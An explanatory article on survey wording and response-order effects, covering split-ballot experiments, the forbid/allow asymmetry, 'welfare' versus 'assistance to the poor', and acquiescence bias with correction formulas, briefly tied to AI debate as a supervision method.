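# Question Wording and Response-Order Effects in Surveys, and What They Imply for AI Debate

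## How survey experiments test wording, and how people arrive at an answer

A question-wording effect is a difference in survey answers caused by the phrasing of the question rather than by differences between respondents. A response-order effect is a difference caused only by the order of the answer options. In January 1979, telephone interviewers asked two random groups of Americans to guess whether there would still be plenty of oil in 25 years or whether it would run out in about 15. In the group that heard "plenty" first, 64 percent chose it, compared with 77 percent in the group that heard it last. In *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, Krosnick (2010) treats this result, obtained by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, as a documented case of systematic measurement error, since a person's view of the oil supply should not depend on which option the interviewer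 reads first. Such effects matter for AI debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a human judge, because the systems would choose the wording of each claim.

### The split-ballot experiment

The oil result comes from a split-ballot experiment, in which a researcher randomly divides one sample in half, gives each half a different version of the question and compares the answers. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* lists some ways to divide the sample: alternate the versions from one respondent to the next, flip a coin, use the last digit of the phone number, or let a computer do it. Random division makes the two halves alike, apart from chance differences, in age, schooling, politics and even traits nobody thought to measure. The version is then the only systematic difference between them, so the researcher can attribute a difference in answers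 to it. That difference, in percentage points, is called the shift, and it was 13 points for the oil question.

A 1998 case shows what goes wrong when pollsters change a question without testing both versions on random halves of a sample. A Gallup poll of August 10–11 gave President Clinton a 58 percent favorable rating. On August 17 he admitted to a relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and Gallup's poll that evening put him at 40 percent. But the earlier poll had asked for an "overall opinion" of Clinton as one name in a list of people in the news, while the new one asked about him alone and "as a person". Because the news and the wording had both changed, nobody could tell which had caused the drop. Frankovic reports in *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results* that Gallup ran a split ballot with both versions the next day, and that the original wording showed no big drop.

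Chance alone will produce some gap between two halves, even if both hear the same question. The researcher therefore compares the shift with its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that random division creates by itself. If shares p₁ and p₂ of the two halves give a certain answer, and the halves contain n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

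Suppose a poll of 1,500 people is split into halves of 750, with answers near 50 percent. The variance for each half is 0.25/750, and the square root of the two variances' sum gives a standard error of 0.026, or 2.6 points, for the difference between the halves. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 5 points, so a smaller shift is compatible with no effect. In a poll of this size, the oil gap would be more than five standard errors from zero.

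Small effects are another matter. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls between 1995 and 2000, all on questions with two answer options, and found that an option gained 2.19 points on average from coming last. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true shift of 2.2 points (statisticians call this chance the power of the test). The shift then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which gives

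n per half = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.022² ≈ 8,100

or more than 16,000 interviews for a single comparison. The Gallup samples averaged 853 people. An experiment of that size has roughly one chance in ten of flagging a true 2.2-point shift, yet 21 percent of the 548 came out significant, which suggests that shifts differ a good deal from question to question and that some are much larger than the average. It also means that "no significant difference" in an ordinary poll is weak reassurance. With 750 people per half, the power falls below 80 percent for any shift under about 7 points.

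Weighting adds more noise, because pollsters usually give extra weight to respondents from groups that the sample under-represents, and uneven weights increase the variance. If the variance rises by half, 750 people give only as much precision as 500 would without weights, and the standard error goes from 2.6 points to 3.2. Still, weights can be useful. Krosnick imagines an edit that changes the answers only of people who did not finish high school. If the sample contains few of them, the edit may look harmless without weights. He advises deciding first whether to test if the edit affected the people in the study or to estimate its effect in a particular population.

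The shift can also understate how many people the wording affects. If the new version moves some people from "plenty" to "all used up" and others the opposite way, the two groups cancel out and only the net change appears. The oil percentages are equally consistent with 13 percent of people giving a different answer under the other version, all in one direction, and with 59 percent doing so, 36 percent one way and 23 percent the other.

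Asking the same people both versions of a question can cause problems. Respondents who notice the repetition may doubt the researcher's competence and stop trying, or they may repeat their first answer to be consistent. They may also assume, as people do in conversation, that nobody asks the same thing twice, and look for a difference in meaning that the researcher never intended. Someone who has just said how satisfied she is with her life may decide that a question about how happy she is with it must be about her moods. Krosnick cites one study suggesting that a 20-minute gap is enough to prevent this, but he doubts that the figure holds for every topic and strongly prefers giving each version to a separate random group.

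### What a shift cannot settle

A split ballot shows that two versions of a question give different answers, but usually not which version is better. Whether a researcher can find out depends on the subject matter. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, separate factual questions from the rest. Income, for example, is a fact that a researcher could at least in theory look up. In one experiment they describe, interviewers asked about family income through a series of yes-or-no questions. When the series began with "more than $5,000" and went up until the respondent said no, 37.5 percent of families reported $15,000 or more. When it began with $25,000 and came down until the respondent said yes, 63.7 percent did. This is what one would expect if some people took the first chance to end the series. Whatever the cause, tax records could in principle show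 which version was more accurate.

Researchers have no record they can use to check whether someone really favors a tax on imported steel. Kalton and Schuman write that, for opinions, research on question form tests consistency rather than validity. They treat a large shift in answers between forms as a warning that the answers are sensitive to form, and a small shift as some reassurance.

Krosnick is more hopeful. He argues that if theory and evidence indicate that people with higher incomes are happier, then the version of a life-satisfaction question whose answers track income more closely is probably the better measure. Kalton and Schuman had already pointed out a weakness in this kind of test. When the answers don't fit the theory, the theory may just as easily be wrong, and when they do fit, the agreement may come from how the researcher asked both questions. The test seems most useful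 when two versions clearly measure the same thing and one of them is noisier. It helps much less when an edit has changed the subject a little, because each version may then be a fair measure of a slightly different opinion.

### From Gallup to Schuman and Presser

By Krosnick's count, researchers have compared ways of asking the same question for about a hundred years, but work on opinion polls took off around 1940, soon after the modern sample survey appeared. That year the pollster Elmo Roper asked two versions of a question about speeches against democracy, one using "forbid" and the other "allow", and Donald Rugg published the comparison in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. Gallup's *Question Wording in Public Opinion Polls* appeared in *Sociometry* in 1941 as well. Rugg and the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril reported further experiments during the war. Stanley Payne's *The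 Art of Asking Questions* (1951) ended this first period. According to *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003), attention to wording then faded for about 25 years, except for research on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, set out to revive research on question wording and gave two reasons why it had died out. The early experiments had often used one-off items that offered little guidance for writing other questionnaires, and they had looked almost entirely at totals, meaning how many people gave each answer. Schuman and Presser studied choices that every questionnaire writer faces, such as whether to use agree-disagree statements, offer a middle option or offer "no opinion". They also examined whether these choices altered the link between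 people's answers and their education. Some choices could alter that link, while others mainly affected the totals.

Their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, collected these experiments and many more, along with repeats of the older ones. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a practitioner's summary, notes how often compelling early results failed to repeat as the two had hoped, and describes their closing chapter as largely a warning that replication is harder than it looks. That is a good reason for caution about any single famous pair of percentages, including the one about oil.

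### Four steps to an answer

The revival brought in ideas from cognitive psychology, including models of how people get from hearing a question to answering it. The models differ in detail, but a common version has four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant information from memory, combines it into a judgment, and reports that judgment in the form the question allows.

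Each step can go wrong in its own way. People misinterpret questions more often than question writers expect. Kalton and Schuman describe British research in which interviewers asked people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programs; very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only one of the 246 respondents knew how to work it out. At the retrieval step, what people recall depends on the cues in the question. Schaeffer and Presser point out that people asked about health practitioners tend to think of physicians and forget to count visits to a nurse. For an opinion question, people draw on a mix of reasons and feelings, and different ones may come to mind on different days. At the judgment step, people use shortcuts, such as inferring that an event is frequent because they can easily recall an instance. At the reporting step, they fit their answer to the response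 format, which is one reason estimates cluster at multiples of five.

All of this takes effort, and respondents get little in return. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed that people therefore settle for an answer that is good enough, which they called *satisficing*, a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. Later work distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, the respondent still goes through all four steps, but carelessly, looking for reasons in favor of whichever option she considers first and stopping when an option seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, she skips retrieval and judgment and takes an answer from some cue in the question, or at random. The shortcuts that Krosnick listed in 1991 include agreeing with whatever the question asserts, endorsing the status quo, giving every item in a list the same rating, saying "don't know" and picking an option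 at random.

Under this theory, satisficing should be more common when the question is difficult, when the respondent is less able to do this kind of mental work, and when she is less motivated to do it well.

The 1987 study was an early test of the last two. It used the 1980 General Social Survey, a national face-to-face survey of American adults, in which a random third of the respondents rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10 percent gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9 percent did so for all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), as the theory predicts for people with greater ability. To test motivation, the study compared parents with people who had no children, assuming that parents care more about the topic. Contrary to the prediction, parents did not vary their ratings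 more.

Krosnick and Alwin themselves call the measure somewhat crude. It can't distinguish a person who sincerely thinks that honesty, self-control and good manners are all extremely important from one who has stopped paying attention. But when they removed the respondents who varied their ratings least, the correlation between valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity went from −0.12 to as far as −0.47, so two attitudes that had looked almost unrelated now looked clearly opposed.

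Changes to a survey can affect how people interpret a question, what they retrieve from memory, or how they form a judgment. In an experiment that Krosnick describes, interviewers told respondents that the government was considering a higher import tax on steel, and that the tax would protect the industry and create jobs for steelworkers but also raise the prices of things made from steel. They then asked respondents how they would vote. Replacing "import tax" with "tariff" would affect interpretation, because some people will not know the word and others will not realize that it is a tax. Omitting the sentence about prices would affect retrieval, because a respondent who would have thought of the cost of her next car may think only of jobs. An earlier question about a far higher tax could affect judgment by making this one look modest, even if the same considerations come to mind.

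The researchers' edit concerned the last step. They asked half the sample whether they would vote for or against the tax, and the other half whether they would vote against or for it. People took longer to answer the second version, which goes against ordinary usage, averaging 4.04 seconds compared with 3.67 for the first.

These assignments are approximate. The sentence about prices supplies a reason, but it also tells the respondent what the question is about, so removing it may affect interpretation as well as retrieval. A person who satisfices may never reach the step that the edit was supposed to influence. A split ballot records only the reported answer, and the same shift can happen in several of these ways, so researchers need further evidence to tell them apart, such as answer times or a comparison of respondents with more and less schooling.

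## Swapping one word: forbid or allow, welfare or help for the poor

Changing one word in a question can make an answer feel harsher or milder to give, so that people who hold the same opinion report it differently. It can also change what the question is about, so that people report an opinion on something else. Either change may move the percentages. If only the tone has changed, two different percentages can't both be right about how many people hold the opinion, but if the subject has changed, both may be accurate. "Forbid" and "allow" are the standard example of a change in tone. Replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" also looks like a change in tone, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

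### Forbid and allow

In the 1940 experiment that Rugg published, half the sample heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent would forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the two figures should match. Researchers call this gap, 21 points here, the forbid/allow asymmetry.

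Schuman and Presser repeated the forbid/allow comparison in the 1970s, in research whose data are archived as *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, a collection of more than 200 experiments from 34 surveys. Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches by then, but the gap between the two wordings remained. Opinion had shifted by about the same amount on both, so a pollster who had used either wording consistently since 1940 would have reported much the same trend.

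Results on other topics were less consistent. Frankovic reports two experiments from the 1989 General Social Survey. In one, 19 percent said the law should forbid marriages between blacks and whites, while 32 percent said the law should not allow them. In the other, 34 percent would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35 percent would not allow it. In New Zealand the same year, 13 percent agreed that the law should allow public speeches that promote racism, but 31 percent disagreed that the law should forbid them.

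Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987), in *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, asked students in Cincinnati and Mannheim whether restaurants and other public places should allow, or forbid, smoking. By telephone, the verb made no significant difference in either country. On paper, 53 percent of the German students would not allow smoking and 33 percent would forbid it, the usual pattern. The American students showed the reverse on paper, where 47 percent would not allow it and 61 percent would forbid it. Bishop and colleagues had no explanation and asked for another replication. The German groups had only about 90 people each, and the difference between telephone and paper was not significant in either country, so some of this may be chance.

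The Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman pooled the forbid/allow experiments done since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999). Across all of them, people were more likely to answer "no, do not forbid" than "yes, allow". The average effect was quite large, but its size varied enormously from one question to the next. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) explain in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that most new experiments would therefore show the expected gap, but its size would be hard to predict, and a few would show the opposite. A later multi-laboratory project found Rugg's effect again, but it used his question about speeches against democracy, so the result is weak evidence about the verbs in general.

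### Why the two answers don't mirror each other

Rugg thought the word "forbid" made people think of something they would otherwise have overlooked. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes him as writing that it "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Schuman and Presser attributed the effect to the tone of both verbs. "Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like encouragement of bad behavior, so people hesitate to endorse either.

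Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), looked instead at people who are indifferent. Someone indifferent to speeches against democracy doesn't want the government to forbid them but doesn't want to come out in favor of them either, so she says no to whichever question she hears. The pollster then counts her as an opponent of the speeches if the question said "allow" and as a defender if it said "forbid". Applied to Rugg's figures, this would mean that 54 percent wanted a ban, 25 percent wanted to permit the speeches, and 21 percent would have said no to both versions. Hippler and Schwarz mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 720 adults in a West German industrial city, got an 87 percent response, and found answers consistent with this explanation. In all, the paper draws on four experiments with 1,008 German adults.

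The percentages alone can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose each person has a position T on a scale that runs from full tolerance of the speeches to full opposition. She says yes to "forbid" when T is above some threshold c_F, and no to "allow" when T is above a threshold c_A. If c_F is higher than c_A, then

share who would not allow − share who would forbid = share of people with T between c_A and c_F

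A harsh-sounding "forbid" raises the threshold c_F, and an "allow" that sounds like approval lowers the threshold c_A. Either change produces a gap. The people between the thresholds may have moderate opinions and find "yes, forbid" too strong, or they may have no opinion. Rugg's 21-point gap is consistent with both possibilities.

Researchers have therefore looked at who those people are. If they are mostly indifferent, the asymmetry should shrink among respondents with strong views. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reviews the conflicting results. In one study the asymmetry disappeared when the analysis excluded respondents who called themselves indifferent. But in about half of the studies, measures of attitude strength were unrelated to the asymmetry, and Krosnick and Schuman found larger wording effects among people with more intense attitudes. Narayan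 and Krosnick found the effect mainly among people with less education.

A different approach is to ask whether the two verbs measure the same opinion in the first place. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested this in two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on attitudes toward ethnic groups. The reasoning works as follows. Write a person's scores on a set of forbid questions and a set of allow questions, with high scores meaning opposition, as

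F = a_F + b_F·T + e_F
A = a_A + b_A·T + e_A

where T is the underlying attitude, a and b describe how people turn that attitude into answers, and e is noise. If both equations contain the same T, psychologists call the two sets *congeneric*. The averages can then differ, because a_F and a_A differ, but the scores should correlate as highly as the noise permits. The usual check divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets' reliabilities, which measure how little noise each contains. With reliabilities of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.7 gives 1, meaning a single attitude. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 0.71, and the two verbs would then be measuring partly different things.

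Holleman found that the forbid and allow questions were congeneric in both experiments, meaning that people brought the same attitude to either question but expressed it differently on the answer scale. This places the effect in reporting, the last of the four steps to an answer, and counts against Rugg's idea that "forbid" brings a different consideration to mind.

How people make that translation is less clear. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman ran ten experiments on what the answer options mean to people and concluded that extreme connotations explain only part of the asymmetry. Answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. A "no" to "allow" might mean that the government should ban something, or only that the respondent doesn't want to approve of it. The allow version therefore measures the attitude less uniformly,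 though Holleman still regards the two versions as equally valid. In *Answering attitudinal questions* (2007), Chessa and Holleman fitted a model of the answering process to the allow data and tested whether it predicted the forbid data. The version that worked had a higher response threshold for "forbid", and it predicted both people's answers and how long they took to give them.

The evidence therefore favors the explanation that people have one attitude but report it differently depending on the verb. Hippler and Schwarz's indifferent respondents would be among the people between the two thresholds, but not everyone there has to be indifferent. If the thresholds differ between groups, for instance because less educated people find "forbid" especially hard to endorse, a comparison of opinions by education would depend on the verb, even though both verbs measure the same attitude. Schuman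 and Presser warned in 1977 that changes in the tone of a word could affect conclusions about how opinions relate to education.

A much larger experiment found both a small average effect and a difference of this kind. Before the 2014 municipal elections in Utrecht, Holleman and colleagues varied the wording of 16 of the 30 statements on a voting advice website, which compares users' opinions with the parties' positions. The analysis covered 31,112 users, who rated their agreement on a five-point scale. Six of the statements had versions such as the most polluting cars "should be allowed in the city centre" and "should be banned from the city centre". On average, users appeared slightly more favorable to the thing being allowed or banned when the statement was negative (3.08) than when it was positive (3.03), as if one user in 20 had moved by one point. For the other ten statements, whose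 versions differed only by a word such as "not", the averages were 3.00 and 2.98.

The effect varies widely around these averages. Under the model, it would lie between −0.59 and +0.69 points for 80 percent of statements like the first six, so a particular statement could easily show no effect or a reversed one. The effect was also larger among users with the least education and political interest (0.39 standard deviations, measured against the spread between questions) than among those with the most (0.06). Holleman and colleagues offer two reasons why their effects are smaller than those in surveys. A five-point scale lets people express a mild opinion, which a yes-or-no choice does not, and people who visit such a site want good advice and are probably willing to think.

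Word pairs other than forbid and allow can have similar effects, but not dependably. In 12 experiments by Kamoen and colleagues, Dutch readers rated a text, such as one about quitting smoking, using 13 pairs of opposite adjectives. Only five pairs gave a difference that held up across the experiments. For example, readers rated a text as more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The scores varied by more than that between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.81. Earlier studies of other pairs had more often found a tendency to say yes to both versions, the opposite of the forbid/allow pattern.

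### Welfare and assistance to the poor

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984 it used different names for the same items. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reports that 25 percent said the country spent too little on "welfare", 64 percent said so about "assistance to the poor" and 69 percent about "caring for the poor". In 1985 the figures were 19 percent for welfare and 65 percent for assistance to the poor. Smith also collected other surveys, going back to 1968, that had asked about both welfare and the poor in some form. The gap averaged 39 points and was never smaller than 29 in his table.

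The effect of saying "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" was still present in 2010. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* reports that two-thirds of respondents in that year's General Social Survey thought the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while one-quarter thought so about welfare. About one in ten thought it spent too much on assistance to the poor, and two in five thought so about welfare. These gaps are about twice the size of Rugg's.

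One common explanation is race. Gerald Wright argued in 1977 that "welfare" was a code word for racism. If so, answers about welfare should follow racial attitudes more closely than answers about the poor do. Smith compared both with answers to 20 questions about race. He used gamma, a measure of association that is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 or −1 when they go together perfectly. The average gamma was 0.228 for welfare and 0.237 for the poor in 1984, and 0.254 and 0.246 in 1985. People with more tolerant racial attitudes favored more spending under both names, to about the same degree. It is hard to see how race could account for a 39-point gap between the two phrases, though it may still affect opinions about welfare.

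Smith preferred another explanation, that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. He again compared correlations, and this time the two phrases differed. Answers about the poor were more strongly associated with political orientation and views on redistribution in 18 of 21 comparisons. In the most telling contrast, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to say that their own taxes were too high (average gamma −0.125 over six surveys), while the relation was slightly reversed for spending on the poor. In 1984, people who felt that public officials didn't care about them tended to favor more spending on the poor but oppose more spending on welfare. Smith thought some of them saw welfare as wasted money rather than as help they might receive.

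All of this evidence is indirect. Smith points out that the surveys had no questions about government waste, and he treats the near-zero link between taxes and welfare in 1985 as an outlier. Still, correlations showed that "forbid" and "allow" measure one attitude, and the correlations for "welfare" and "the poor" are consistent with two attitudes that only partly overlap.

### Whether the two phrases name the same programs

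Calling the 39 points a bias assumes that people think of the same programs when they hear either phrase. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* (Huber and Paris 2013) examines this assumption. If it holds, many Americans would give opposite answers about the same spending depending on its label. But a respondent who thinks of different programs can give both answers without contradicting herself. She might want more public housing and less cash aid, and think of public housing when she hears "assistance to the poor" and cash aid when she hears "welfare".

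Respondents may not take "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" to mean the same thing. The Shanker Institute supposes that most people know "assistance to the poor" describes welfare, but notes that the program most people think of as welfare, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, is a tiny fraction of the American welfare state. It adds that some respondents may correctly believe that welfare is only one kind of assistance to the poor and prefer other kinds, such as public housing or food stamps.

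Smith's table shows that this argument has a limit in the case of food stamps. In the University of Michigan's 1982 election study, 14.5 percent said the government spent too little on food stamps, compared with 19.3 percent for welfare. Food stamps are a specific program that helps people eat, so they should have drawn more support than welfare if people disliked welfare only because they preferred other kinds of help to cash payments. Smith suggests that people associate food stamps with the same waste and abuse. Help for the unemployed did better than welfare, by 12 points on average, perhaps because it avoids that image and reminds people of work.

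So the swap probably changes both the subject and the tone. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to ask people which programs they count under each phrase, then compare the spending answers of those who count the same programs under both. Any remaining gap would be due to tone. The General Social Survey's spending question can't separate them because it records only how people feel about the spending, not what they think it pays for.

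Smith was more worried about how people would use the results from a single version of the question. A politician who saw only the welfare item might conclude that cutting public assistance was safe, while officials who run welfare programs might conclude from the item on the poor that the public supported them. He advised using several measures of the same thing.

### Smaller swaps

Sometimes changing a word obviously changes what a question is about. Smith cites surveys in which 46 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but only 29 percent in "professors", and 48 percent in "the military" but only 21 percent in "military leaders". Few people would call either result a bias, since an institution is different from the people who work in it or run it.

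Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* describes a January 2019 experiment that asked half the respondents whether there were plenty of "jobs" in their area and the other half whether there were plenty of "good jobs". Sixty percent said there were plenty of jobs and 48 percent said there were plenty of good jobs, and the difference appeared among both Republicans and Democrats. Good jobs are a subset of jobs, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The gap suggests that about 12 percent of people seem to think their area has plenty of jobs but not plenty of good ones. If someone reported the 60 percent figure as if it were about good jobs, the mistake would be in the report and not in the question.

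Adding the word "freedom" is harder to classify. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether a person who was against all churches and religion should "be allowed to speak", or should "be allowed the freedom to speak". Both versions ask for the same decision and neither is obviously harsher, but support rose from 65.8 to 71.7 percent when "freedom" was added. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in probability samples from 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. Silber and colleagues argue that it appears only where people especially value freedom, which they judged from a European survey of values and the words of national anthems. Anthems are an indirect measure, and 11 countries are few for this comparison, but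 the results suggest that a word can change answers by appealing to a value that some audiences hold more strongly than others.

Many swaps don't change the results. CBS News and the *New York Times* regularly test variations of politicians' names, such as "Rudolph" and "Rudy" Giuliani, or Hillary Clinton with and without "Rodham". Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS, wrote that their recent tests had found no difference. Some effects fade over time. Earlier in the Iraq war, more Americans said the war had been worth the costs when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it mentioned "the result of the war". In later polls, the difference was small or not significant.

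## Asking people to agree with a statement

In Rugg's experiment, "no" gained support whichever verb the interviewer used. With most statements, "yes" gains support because of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing whatever a statement says. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) refers to more than one hundred studies that have demonstrated it. Asking for agreement is still popular, even in referendum questions that begin "Do you agree", partly because one set of answers fits almost any statement. An interviewer can go from a respondent's health to abortion to how often she feels sad without reading out new options. But the side the researcher puts in the statement picks up extra support, which would have gone to the other side if the researcher had reversed the statement.

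Schuman and Presser measured this with a question about the causes of crime. They asked one group of respondents whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and another group whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. A third group chose between the two statements. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6 percent of the first group agreed, but only 43.2 percent of the second group disagreed. Both figures count people who blame individuals, so they should match. If everyone else in the second group agreed, that is 56.8 percent, so a majority of each group agreed with the statement it heard.

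In 1974 and 1982, the General Social Survey asked half its sample whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half chose from three options: men are better suited, men and women are equally suited, or women are better suited. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, found that 47.0 percent agreed with the statement in 1974, while 33.1 percent of those given the options chose men. In 1982 the figures were 37.7 and 24.4 percent, so both versions showed much the same decline in the belief. Acquiescence may not explain the whole gap between the versions, because the second also offered "equally suited", an answer that people given the statement had to think of themselves.

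The gap was largest among people with little schooling. In 1982, 54.5 percent of those who had not finished 12 years of school agreed with the statement, but only 32.7 percent picked men when they had a choice. Among people with at least some college, the figures were 24.3 and 19.9 percent. The two groups differed by 30 points on the statement and 13 on the choice.

Acquiescence can also hide a disagreement. Criminologists had concluded that Americans are pragmatic about crime, because people who blame the offender's character seem about as ready as anyone else to blame his circumstances. *The Pragmatic American*, a study in *Criminology*, suggests that this pattern may come from asking about both causes in statements where agreeing always means blaming the cause mentioned. People who agree with everything will then blame both character and circumstances, and enough of them can cancel out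 a real tendency among other respondents to blame one or the other. To test this, the study surveyed 826 adults in 2013 and gave a random group only statements worded this way.

### Why claims of fact are most exposed

A person who has never thought about crime policy can still work out an opinion from her values, but she can't use them to work out whether the Chinese currency rose or fell against the dollar in August 2015. If people fall back on agreeing when they don't know the answer, they should do so often with factual claims about things remote from their lives.

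Acquiescence also distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose that 10 percent of respondents agree with anything. If half of the others believe a claim, 55 percent of all respondents will agree with it, which overstates the belief by a tenth. If only 2 percent of the others believe it, nearly 12 percent will agree, and the belief will look about six times as common as it is.

Despite this, most research on false beliefs asks for agreement. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, looked at 28 published studies that asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement. Of these, 27 used agree/disagree, yes/no, or true/false questions.

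### Estimating the bias from a claim and its negation

A researcher can estimate how much acquiescence contributes by giving one random group the claim and another group its negation. Survey researchers call these opposite-keyed versions. Suppose that a share a of people always agree, and that a share t of the rest believe the claim and answer accordingly. Then

p(claim) = a + (1 − a)t
p(negation) = a + (1 − a)(1 − t)

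where p is the share who agree with each version. Adding the two lines gives 1 + a, because the believers and non-believers among the rest together make up 1 − a. So

a = p(claim) + p(negation) − 1
t = (p(claim) − a) / (1 − a)

If 40 percent agree with a claim and 75 percent agree with its negation, the total is 115 percent, so a, the share who agree with anything, is 15 percent. Then t, the share of the rest who believe the claim, is (0.40 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 29 percent. Reporting that 40 percent believe the claim would therefore overstate belief by about 11 points. With 750 people per version, the margin of error on a is about 5 points. For the crime statements, the same calculation gives 16.4 percent who agree with anything and 52 percent of the rest who blame individuals.

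The 29 percent describes only the people who don't always agree. The others said yes to both versions, so their answers don't show what they believe. If none of them believes the claim, the figure for everyone is 25 percent, and if all of them do, it is 40 percent. Hill and Roberts use a slightly different correction, which averages the share who agree with the claim (40 percent) and the share who disagree with its negation (25 percent). The result is 32.5 percent, which assumes that half of the people who always agree believe the claim. To compare groups such as liberals and conservatives, Hill and Roberts weight the answers so that each version counts equally. Acquiescence then raises the estimates in one half of the sample and lowers them in the other, and the two effects cancel on average.

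These corrections assume that people acquiesce as readily to the negation as to the claim, which Hill and Roberts acknowledge is untested. The formula also gives only the net effect. If a share d of people disagree with everything, the result is a − d, so a survey with many people who always agree and many who always disagree could show no bias.

Without a "not sure" option, a researcher can estimate a, the share of people who agree with both a claim and its negation, by adding the shares who agree with each and subtracting 1. If a share u choose "not sure" under both versions, this formula gives a − u, which is too low. The researcher should instead subtract the share who disagree with the negation from the share who agree with the claim, which gives a whether or not anyone is unsure.

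The two versions must also be true opposites, which is hard to achieve. Hill and Roberts paired the claim that American officials planned the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they wanted a war in the Middle East with the claim that officials tried to prevent the attacks and did not want such a war. A person can reject both, for example because she thinks that officials were negligent, or that they wanted a war but had nothing to do with the attacks. The gap on this question was −12.5 points, so it can't be read as a share of people.

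Random answers are another problem. Suppose that 2 percent of attentive people believe a claim, and that a tenth of the sample picks "true" or "false" at random. About 7 percent will seem to believe the claim under either version. The gap between versions is zero, so the correction doesn't remove this error.

### Conspiracy theories and political facts

Hill and Roberts ran six surveys between 2016 and 2021, three in the United States and three in China, with about 8,000 respondents. They used 53 questions, some from earlier studies and some of their own, and wrote a reversed version of each. They randomly assigned which version of a question each respondent saw. For example, some people judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he had not. On 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the original claim when they could do so by agreeing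 than when they had to reject its opposite.

Some of the gaps were very large. In the 2020 American survey, 64 percent agreed that the FBI director had told Congress on October 28, 2016, about newly discovered emails relevant to the investigation of Hillary Clinton, but only 22 percent rejected a statement that he had kept the discovery to himself. He did tell Congress, so here the original wording makes the public look better informed. For the false claim that he later said new emails had changed his conclusion that Clinton should face no charges, 44 percent agreed with the original wording and 11 percent rejected the reversed version.

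Hill and Roberts put the inflation at up to 50 percent. On the question about October 28, for example, 64 percent is about 50 percent higher than 43 percent, the average of the two versions. But the same American respondents gave similar answers to both versions of the question about whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. This means that *a* does not represent a fixed group of people who agree with everything, so a researcher making the correction has to estimate it separately for each question.

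The Chinese respondents showed a larger bias on average, perhaps because several of the claims concerned American politics. The gap reached 43 points on whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States.

Imperfect negations don't seem to explain the overall result. Hill and Roberts define the bias as half the gap between versions. It averaged 8.9 points on the 35 questions with an unambiguous reversal and 7.3 on the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

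Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias either. Some of the surveys asked respondents for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a statement was true, and offered them money for accurate answers. One statement said that Trump's 2018 budget would cut food stamps by more than $60 billion over five years, and its opposite said less than $60 billion. Someone with no idea should answer about 50 to either, yet the two versions differed by 46 points. That survey used a nationally representative panel run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, so careless online volunteers probably don't explain the gap.

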